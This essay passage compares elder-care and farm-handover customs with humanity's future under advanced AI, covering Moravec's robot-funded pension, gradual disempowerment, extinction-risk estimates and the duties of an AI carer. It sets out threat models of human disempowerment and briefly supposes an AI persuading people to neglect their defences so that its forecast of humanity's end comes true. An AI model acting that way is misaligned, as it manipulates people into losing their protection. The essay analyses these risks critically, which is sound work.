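### People with no farm to hand over

A labourer who owned nothing could not make such a bargain. Married children usually had their own households and lived on their own wages, so they could rarely support a parent and young children at once. The law of 1601 made families responsible for their elderly poor, but Smith finds limited evidence that anyone enforced it. Much of the help came from the parish, which taxed local property to pay for it. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, old people were at most a tenth of the population but between half and four fifths of those receiving relief.

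These payments were rarely generous. In the north and west of England, the average pension was below ten pence a week. Most parishes paid a pension on top of whatever the old person could still earn, and raised it as that person could do less. Smith thinks these pensions were most distinctive for being regular and dependable. Old people who wrote to the parish officers in the decades around 1800 clearly felt entitled to them.

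This is the plainest case of the norm of secure upkeep. The parish owed upkeep to old people because they could no longer support themselves, but Thomas owed it to Alice because she had given up her rent, and he would have owed it even if she had been thirty and healthy. People who give up their means of living at someone else's request therefore have at least as good a claim to secure upkeep as people who lose it through frailty.

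A claim of either kind can still be hard to live on. A Swiss study, *Quality of life after farm transfer* (2007), found that many retired farmers were relieved to give up responsibility for the farm. But those without the right to stay there could run short of money, because the state pension did not cover their living costs.

### A pension from birth

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He started from an economic problem. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services and mostly work to amuse one another. But service workers' money ultimately comes from customers who earned it on farms and in factories, and robots don't buy services. The owners of the robot industries would accumulate the money, and in the extreme case their warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

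Moravec proposed taxing the robot industries and paying the money out through Social Security, the American public pension, which in practice already moves income from workers to retired people. The government would gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth" until the pension supported most of the population. Moravec thought voters would insist on something like this rather than be ruled by a small class who had inherited the robots. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

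This scheme does not require people to decline. A five-year-old girl would draw her pension before she had developed her adult abilities. Moravec even expected people on Earth to improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits, so human ability, H, could rise throughout the retirement. People would retire because nobody needed their work, much as a farmer of sixty might retire because his son was ready to take over.

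The scheme therefore differs from the picture in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec imagined that people would live for a time on the machines' work. Then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes, as grown children do, and humans would fade away like aged parents. The pension does not require humans to fade away, since a government could pay it for ten thousand years to people who were in no sense old.

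Moravec expected people's main job as citizens to be protecting their benefits through voting. Robots would have no vote, and he thought the vote would be one of the few advantages people still had. Citizens could fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved, if necessary with force bought from other companies. They could also require every corporate mind to contain a version of human law, so that it would not want to cheat. Competition law would keep companies from growing too large or acting together.

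### The four tests applied

| Test | Farm handed over by agreement | Pension paid by robot industries |
|---|---|---|
| Was the choice informed? | Mostly, because neighbours had done the same | Hardly, because nobody has lived this way |
| Were there real alternatives? | Often, unless a lord insisted | Few, and the main one is to leave Earth |
| Who enforces the promise? | A court and community outside the household | The people who receive the pension, with the help of machines |
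| Is it revocable? | Usually, if the other side broke its promise | In law, but perhaps not in practice |

Medieval parents knew many of the risks of handing their property over to their children. They had learned from the Bible not to give it away while they lived. Preachers told of a son who took over his mother's property and turned her out. One evening she came to the door to beg, and he hid his chicken dinner in a chest until she had gone. When he opened the chest, the chicken had become a snake, which coiled round his neck and would not let go. A farmer could also see how his neighbour's daughter treated her father.

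Nobody has yet lived in a world that doesn't need human work, so voters could not know in the same way what they were agreeing to. Moravec reasonably points out that hunter-gatherers in good country worked little and seem to have enjoyed their free time, but they could feed themselves. Lowering the pension age gradually would also make the choice harder to see. A cut from 65 to 64 would seem a small kindness, as would each later cut, and there might never be an election on whether everybody should retire.

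An old farmer could usually keep the farm and hire help, or choose another successor. He had fewer options if he owned little, since hospitals and gilds supported only some of the aged, according to ORB. Under Moravec's plan, people could still choose how to spend their retirement, and some communities might imitate an earlier century. But hardly anyone could earn a living competing with the robots, so these communities would depend on the pension too. Anyone who wanted to grow beyond human limits would have to leave Earth and give up their income, vote and police protection in exchange for a single payment to set up a home in space. Moravec presents this as a generous escape clause, but it offers no alternative to someone who only wants to run a bakery.

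The difference in enforcement is larger. If Thomas starved Alice, she could go to a mayor who did not depend on him for food. Pensioners who had to discipline a robot company would rely on other robot companies to do it. This might work if the companies were rivals with little to gain from helping one another, but they would all gain from ending the tax. Suppose the companies pay 100 in tax, which people receive as pensions and spend entirely on the companies' goods. The companies get their 100 back, but have used 40 worth of energy and materials to make the goods. If the tax stopped, they would lose their human customers and be 40 better off.

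Each company would still compete hard for those customers while the tax lasted, which may be why Moravec expects human consumers to shape what the robots become. But consumers would have this power only because of the tax, which depends on their votes. Moravec relies on built-in laws to keep the companies from wanting to escape the tax, though he expects those laws to matter less and less in space, where company divisions would alter themselves without direction from voters.

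A parent who took back a farm had an asset that somebody else would want. Voters could in principle close the robot industries, but they would then have to grow food and run hospitals themselves, and after a few generations of retirement they might not know how. They would be better off if they had kept title to the land, power stations and machines and only leased them out. A tax is a weaker claim than a title, because the companies own everything until the government collects. In this respect, Moravec's pensioners resemble John Feyrewyn more than Alice.

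### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general reason to doubt that such a promise would last. They argue that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. That need gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

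States show the problem most clearly. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, can be less attentive to their citizens. Suppose a state raises 90% of its revenue from people's work and spending. A general strike would soon ruin it. If 95% came from AI companies instead, a strike would cost the state at most 5% of its revenue, and the strikers would depend on it for their pensions.

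The objection therefore applies directly to Moravec's pension. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lose their economic power and the state compensates them with payments, the state gains economic power over them. They call this shifting the burden. Human control over the economy would then depend on human control over the state, just when the state had less reason to respond to its citizens. AI could also do much of the work of police and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd.

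They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. A pension fixed in money would not protect them against that, but one fixed in food and heating, like Alice's, might. Both outcomes concern power rather than ability, so a woman could suffer no absolute decline in ability and still be unable to buy a house or influence a law.

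#### A result that nobody chose

This can happen without the machines plotting it. Suppose two accountancy firms each earn 10 while both employ people. If one switches to AI, it takes most of the other's clients, so it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both switch, competition drives down their fees and each earns 6. Each firm does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and earn 6 instead of 10. The clients may be better off, but nobody, including them, decided that accountancy should stop needing people.

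Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressures almost everywhere. Armies will adopt AI because rival armies do. People may turn to AI companions because real friends have less patience, and may eventually need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with a court. Somebody consents to each step, usually for a sensible reason, but nobody chooses the dependence as a whole the way a farmer does when he decides about all of his land at once and can read the terms.

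This also makes the problem harder than building obedient machines. Every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while the owners together removed people from one activity after another. Moravec's built-in laws would prevent companies from cheating, but could not stop a government from lawfully cutting the pension.

#### Replies

One objection is that people, warned by honest AI advisers, would notice what was happening and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This is a reason for concern but not proof, because governments did eventually restrict tobacco, although very late.

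Another reply is that institutions have often supported people they didn't need. English parishes paid pensions to widows of eighty who would never work again, and modern states spend heavily on the retired. The parish record is mixed, however. In the late eighteenth century, farms in parts of England came to rely on younger men, and older women lost work such as spinning. Smith finds that parishes went on supporting these women, but their weekly pensions stagnated and more of them ended up in workhouses.

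The people who paid for those pensions also had elderly parents and expected to grow old themselves. Robot companies have neither reason to be generous. Oil states that have stayed democratic may be a better comparison. Norway has had large oil revenues for about half a century and still holds free elections, probably in large part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that well-established institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and pay taxes, so we can't tell from its example whether those institutions would survive if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

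The later paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the scenario as a chain of events: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to survive. It places much of the remedy late in that chain, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A pension would prevent the last step, and it would be cruel to withhold one because it might create a new dependence. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a pension would keep people alive without restoring their power to insist that it be paid.

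*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques these gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. AI has not stalled in 2026, so the first assumption looks safer than it did. The second needs a separate argument, because people would stay in charge, even with very capable AI, if they kept ownership of it and could still take it away from governments or companies that neglected them. Nobody has a worked-out plan for this, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that their own suggestions do not amount to one.

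### Deciding for people not yet born

Alice's agreement ended when she died. A farmer's agreement likewise covered only his own old age. Thirty years later his son, who by then had the land to bargain with, could make a different agreement with his own children, or make no agreement at all. But under a pension from birth, everyone born after it began would be retired before they could agree to anything.

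It may seem unfair to count this against the pension, since nobody consents to the world they are born into, and nobody alive today agreed to farming or the motor car. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that laws and constitutions should lapse after nineteen years, because the dead have no right to bind the living. Madison answered that the living also inherit improvements, and may fairly have to bear some of the burden. A girl born into Moravec's world would inherit much better medicine and freedom from drudgery, and she might well be glad that her great-grandparents had gone ahead without her consent.

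If she grows up, takes the money and stays, that doesn't by itself imply her agreement. David Hume made this kind of point in 1748 with the example of a man who is carried aboard a ship asleep and wakes up at sea. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority merely by staying, because he would drown if he left. For most people, emigrating to space without an income would be about the same kind of exit.

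Parents make serious decisions for children who are too young to agree, such as whether a baby should have an operation. But they have to act for the child's good, they should leave any decision that can wait until she is old enough to make it, and they lose this authority when she grows up. One generation could claim similar authority over later ones if it accepted the same limits. It might adopt the pension, but it would have to leave its grandchildren able to end it.

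Jefferson's nineteen years suggest one way to do this. Each generation could vote on whether to continue the arrangement. It would need something to fall back on if it voted no, because nobody would vote to end the arrangement if that meant starving. The public would have to own enough land and machinery to live on, and enough people would have to know how to run them without AI. Maintaining this fallback would be expensive, and a generation that had never needed it would be tempted to save the money.

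Refusing the pension would also mean deciding for people not yet born, who might lose years of leisure and health because their ancestors were nervous. But refusal is easier to reverse, since later generations can still accept, whereas a generation that accepts and gives up its land and skills may leave its grandchildren with nothing to bargain with.

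## Whether humanity is near the end of its life

Several rules for looking after the very old assume that their lives will end soon. The novelist Hugh Howey makes the same assumption about humanity in *Like Unto Children*. He expects robots to feel compassion for people, much as people feel it for "our elders as they wind down toward the ends of their lives". Machines would have no need to destroy humanity with lasers, he argues, because it is already nearing its end. He thinks people will eventually die out and won't mind, because they will love the machines as their children and see that the world is in better hands.

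Howey thinks people will be more fragile, less capable and more temporary than their machines. These comparisons don't show that humanity is near the end of its life. A thirty-year-old woman is not near death, even though giant tortoises live longer than people. Howey even suggests that people might stay on Earth while the sun runs down, which will take about five billion years.

### Counting age by the years that remain

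The demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov measure age both by years lived and by *prospective age*, which depends on how many more years a person can expect to live. If a 45-year-old in 2050 can expect as many more years as a 35-year-old could in 2000, her prospective age is 35. She may behave in many ways like that 35-year-old because, as Sanderson and Scherbov point out, saving and many other decisions depend on the years ahead. Sanderson (2016) counts people as old once their age group has, on average, fewer than fifteen years left.

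End-of-life norms also depend on how much time is left. A doctor may advise a ninety-year-old woman against a harsh treatment that takes ten years to bring benefits, because she probably won't live that long. If ninety-year-olds could expect to live another forty years, the same advice would be negligent.

Average life expectancy worldwide is 73 years, according to the United Nations (2024), so fifteen years is about a fifth of a life. A species typically lasts a million years, and a fifth of that is 200,000 years. By this rough standard, humanity is old if it can expect to survive for less than another 200,000 years.

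### Humanity's age in human years

In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed with the roughly one million years a typical species lasts, and concludes that humanity is in its adolescence. Humanity has lived about a fifth of that span, which corresponds to age sixteen in an eighty-year human life.

Humanity may be somewhat older than that. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a Moroccan fossil from about 315,000 years ago, although its skull may have more primitive features. The paper also collects estimates of how long related species lasted. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a typical mammal species' lifespan as one to two million years. The table uses an age of 300,000 years for humanity and converts the results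 to the scale of an eighty-year human life.

| Comparison | Lifespan in years | Share humanity has lived | Equivalent human age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, at the highest fossil-based extinction rate | 560,000 | 54% | 43 |
| Median human-like species, corrected for gaps in the fossil record | 970,000 | 31% | 25 |
| Typical mammal, lower figure | 1 million | 30% | 24 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.7 million | 18% | 14 |
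| Typical mammal, upper figure | 2 million | 15% | 12 |

Even the least favourable comparison puts humanity in its early forties. Humanity would be younger still if species normally die out much more slowly than biologists had assumed, as De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*.

But these conversions assume that a species uses up its lifespan as a person does. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so old people can expect fewer remaining years than young people. A species' risk of extinction doesn't seem to rise with age in this way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a constant risk fits the fossil record well for many kinds of organism. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), and the average time remaining is 1/μ, however long the species has already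 lasted. At a yearly risk of one in a million, a species that has lasted 900,000 years can still expect another million, just as it could when it first appeared.

On this model, humanity's prospective age therefore never increases, so humanity is as young as it ever was. That makes it a baby, though not in Hinton's sense. *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, also places humanity in its infancy, but on the grounds that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. That is only how long humanity could last, though, and most species die out long before their planet becomes uninhabitable.

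Ord compares humanity to an adolescent partly because teenagers get into trouble. The comparison is a good warning about danger but a poor guide to who should decide, since parents may lawfully overrule a sixteen-year-old. A capable adult in just as much danger keeps the right to make her own decisions.

### How low the natural risk is

Because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate its extinction risk by asking which rates are compatible with its survival so far. They conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years at the higher rate, and about a one-in-ten chance at the lower. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the yearly risk is below 1 in 870,000.

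These limits on risk imply that the average time remaining is almost certainly more than 14,000 years and probably more than 87,000. Our species' record is too short to guarantee the 200,000 remaining years that would keep humanity from counting as old. The record of our genus easily guarantees them, but a genus can survive the loss of most of its species, so that record may make our own species look safer than it is.

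Humanity's long record of survival might also reflect luck, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can ask how long it has lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that this usually makes little difference. If the risk of extinction were high, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly be those that did so early, and their past would be short. This argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to appear. The researchers think such a fixed timetable is implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

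We can infer little from past survival about dangers that people have created. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with the fossil record.

### Gott's estimate

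In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate humanity's remaining time without knowing anything about the threats it faces. He assumed that we are not observing humanity at a special moment. The share of its lifetime that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

If *f* is the fraction of a species' total lifespan that has passed, the remaining time equals the past time multiplied by (1 − *f*)/*f*. This is 39 times the past time if *f* is 0.025, and a thirty-ninth of it if *f* is 0.975. For a species 300,000 years old, the remaining time is therefore between about 7,700 years and 11.7 million years, with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, the chance of extinction within the next century is about 1 in 3,000.

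The physicist Carlton Caves objected in 2000 that Gott's rule ignores what people know about the thing in question. By the rule, any dog has an even chance of living to twice its present age. Caves picked out some dogs over ten years old and offered to bet that they would not live that long. The rule is most reasonable when people know only a thing's age, but they know a good deal about dogs and something about species.

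The answer also depends on what one counts. Writing is about 5,000 years old, so the rule gives literate civilisation between 130 and 195,000 more years. Counting births gives less time. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas et al., 2024) uses an estimate of about 120 billion births so far. If a present-day person is a random member of everyone who will ever live, between 3 billion and 4.7 trillion births remain. At about 135 million births a year, those would take between 23 and 35,000 years. Gott's principle does not settle whether to treat ourselves as living at a random time or as being random people.

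The rule also assumes that we are asking at an ordinary moment, which is doubtful now. A wedding guest who applied it to a marriage one hour old would be 95% confident that the marriage would end within 39 hours. Gott accepted that his rule fails in such cases, since the guest is there because the marriage is beginning. Someone who asks about humanity's future because AI has just overtaken it has a similar reason to think the moment is unusual. We can't tell from the rule whether that makes the end nearer or further off.

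### An older population and fewer births

Humanity is ageing in one obvious sense. People aged 65 and over now outnumber children aged five and under for the first time in recorded history, according to the US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026). The United Nations expects them to outnumber everyone under 18 by the late 2070s.

A species doesn't grow old because its members do, any more than a university grows young by admitting freshmen. The average age can rise because people live longer, and the average person may then have more years left than before. Demographers can account for this by defining old age by years remaining instead of years lived. If people of 70 become as healthy and have as many years left as people of 65 used to, fewer of them count as old.

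Falling fertility is the more serious challenge. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), its newest edition, gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population grows from 8.2 billion to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the peak will come sooner. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they say fertility has probably already fallen below replacement worldwide.

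If fertility stays below replacement, the population could shrink as fast as it once grew. Spears and colleagues calculate that if the world converged on 1.2 births per woman, East Asia's level today, there would be 1 billion people in 2340 and half as many forty years later. In scenarios where fertility never recovers, only about 26 billion births remain, so four fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. By that count, humanity is about 66 in an eighty-year life, rather than 24.

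Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that nobody will be alive in 2394 if the number of children under five per adult of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. But at that rate, adults in two centuries would be having less than a twentieth as many young children as today, and Swanson and Tayman give no good reason why the fall should continue so far.

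A more moderate worry, that low fertility will persist, has better support. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered, and they expect this to continue. Unlike the decline of an ageing body, low fertility could be reversed, because children in a shrinking population are born as young as any others and could grow up to have enough children to replace their generation. Spears and colleagues estimate that the population would settle at about 8 billion if a return to replacement fertility began in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it began in 2175. Even the lower figure is far more than the few million people alive before farming.

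Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that a smaller population might die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. Falling fertility could therefore put humanity in more danger without making it old.

### Dying and endangered

Extinction from AI is harder to fit into a measure based on years remaining. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance within thirty years works out to roughly 0.35 to 0.75% a year. If that risk continued indefinitely, humanity could expect about 135 to 285 more years, which would make it extremely old by the 200,000-year standard.

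A short life expectancy does not by itself mean that someone is near the end of their life. A climber of 25 who is stranded on a ledge in a storm may have less time left, on average, than her grandmother of 90, but we would still send a rescue team rather than a hospice nurse. She differs from her grandmother in how much time a rescue would give her. If she gets down, she can expect another sixty years, whereas if doctors cure her grandmother's pneumonia, the grandmother's heart may fail the following winter.

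A being is *dying* if its own condition will end its life soon and removing any single threat would gain it little time. It is *endangered* if removing a threat would give it back most of a long life. The dying need comfort, company and a chance to finish what matters to them, whereas the endangered need someone to remove the threat and enough strength to survive if that fails. For humanity, meeting the needs of the endangered means safer AI, defences against pandemics and perhaps stores of food. Work of this kind would be a poor use of the time left to someone who is dying.

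If each new technology brought another threat as fast as people dealt with the last, humanity's risk of extinction could rise with time, as an old person's risk of death does. This is the strongest argument for calling humanity old, and nobody can rule it out. But the risk of extinction depends on people's decisions, which cannot make an old person young again. For example, countries have cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to fewer than 13,000 now.

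Any danger AI poses also comes from the party cast as the caring child. A son who might kill his mother can't cite her short life expectancy as a reason to plan her funeral. Howey's robots don't need lasers because they can wait for humanity to die out, but on present evidence waiting alone would take many thousands of years.

### What nearness to death justifies

Putting comfort before long-term gain is sensible when the gain will come too late. Suppose a course of exercises takes away 10 units of a patient's comfort now and adds 1 unit a year for as long as she lives. She gains 20 units overall if she lives another thirty years, but loses 7 if she lives only three. Many of humanity's investments, such as basic research and slowing climate change, also require sacrifices now for later benefits, but over much longer periods. An AI that predicted humanity was near its end might advise governments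 to drop these investments and spend the money on making everybody comfortable. It could also make its forecast come true by persuading people to neglect the defences that would have saved them.

Individual people will still die, and they should have good palliative care whatever happens to the species. An AI can focus on a dying person's comfort without concluding that younger people no longer need schools.

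How people settle their affairs also depends on how close they are to death. An old woman may sign over her house to her son while she can still explain her wishes. A healthy woman of forty usually makes a will instead, which she can rewrite and which transfers nothing until she dies. Humanity might plan for a catastrophe in the same way, for example by deciding who should preserve its libraries, but it has no comparable reason to transfer its power stations or courts to machines in advance.

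Howey cares most about the norm of making way for heirs. He observes that people already replace themselves in every generation and take some joy in being surpassed. One objection is that they do this only because they must die. Howey answers that after 40,000 years, an immortal person would have forgotten so much that their life would be more like a string of separate lives with one name, which successive generations already provide.

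This is a thoughtful argument against immortality for individuals, but it also counts against the extinction of the species. If new generations already renew humanity, it doesn't need machines to do so. Parents who step aside leave room for their children, but human children would have no place if humanity faded away, as Moravec once imagined. A healthy professor of 65 may still owe younger colleagues a turn at her job, and if AI systems turn out to have interests, people might likewise owe them a share of resources. But that would be a matter of fairness between parties who both intend to stay, so neither would have to disappear.

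### Care without a natural end

Most elder care ends within a few years, when the person dies, and this limits the harm a carer can do. A carer for humanity would have no such limit. Suppose the carer has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 5% over five years and 63% over a century, and over a thousand years it is almost certain. To keep the chance at 5% over a thousand years, the carer would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 1 in 20,000.

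Small errors also add up. If too much help lowered people's abilities by 1% a year, an old man would lose about 5% in his last five years and might never notice, but a population would lose nearly two thirds over a century. The longer the care lasts, the more it matters that people regularly manage without it and that someone can reverse any mistakes.

The burden on the carer has no time limit either. A woman may give up her job for two years to nurse her father, partly because she knows it won't be for fifty. Nobody could owe such devotion for ever. An AI might not find the work a burden, and the yearly cost might be a trivial part of what a rich economy produces. But if the AI has interests, a duty to put people first indefinitely would be far heavier than anything a human child owes. The duty would have to be light enough to leave the AI room for other aims, which is easier if people haven't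 declined, since they need less looking after.

The greatest difference may be in how long temporary restrictions last. When a nurse puts up bed rails for a man with a month to live, it hardly matters whether she calls them temporary. A rule that kept all laboratories from studying certain viruses until the danger passed could last for centuries, because there might always be some danger. Britain introduced income tax in 1799 to pay for war with France and abolished it after the war. Robert Peel brought it back in 1842 for three years, and it has remained in force ever since. It is still formally temporary, since it lapses every April unless Parliament renews it.

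Most people would agree that Britain still needs the tax. But an end date protects people only if somebody can refuse to renew the measure. Under an AI's care, the people a restriction affects should decide whether to renew it. The AI should have to give fresh reasons for it each time, on a fixed date, even if it thinks the emergency isn't over.
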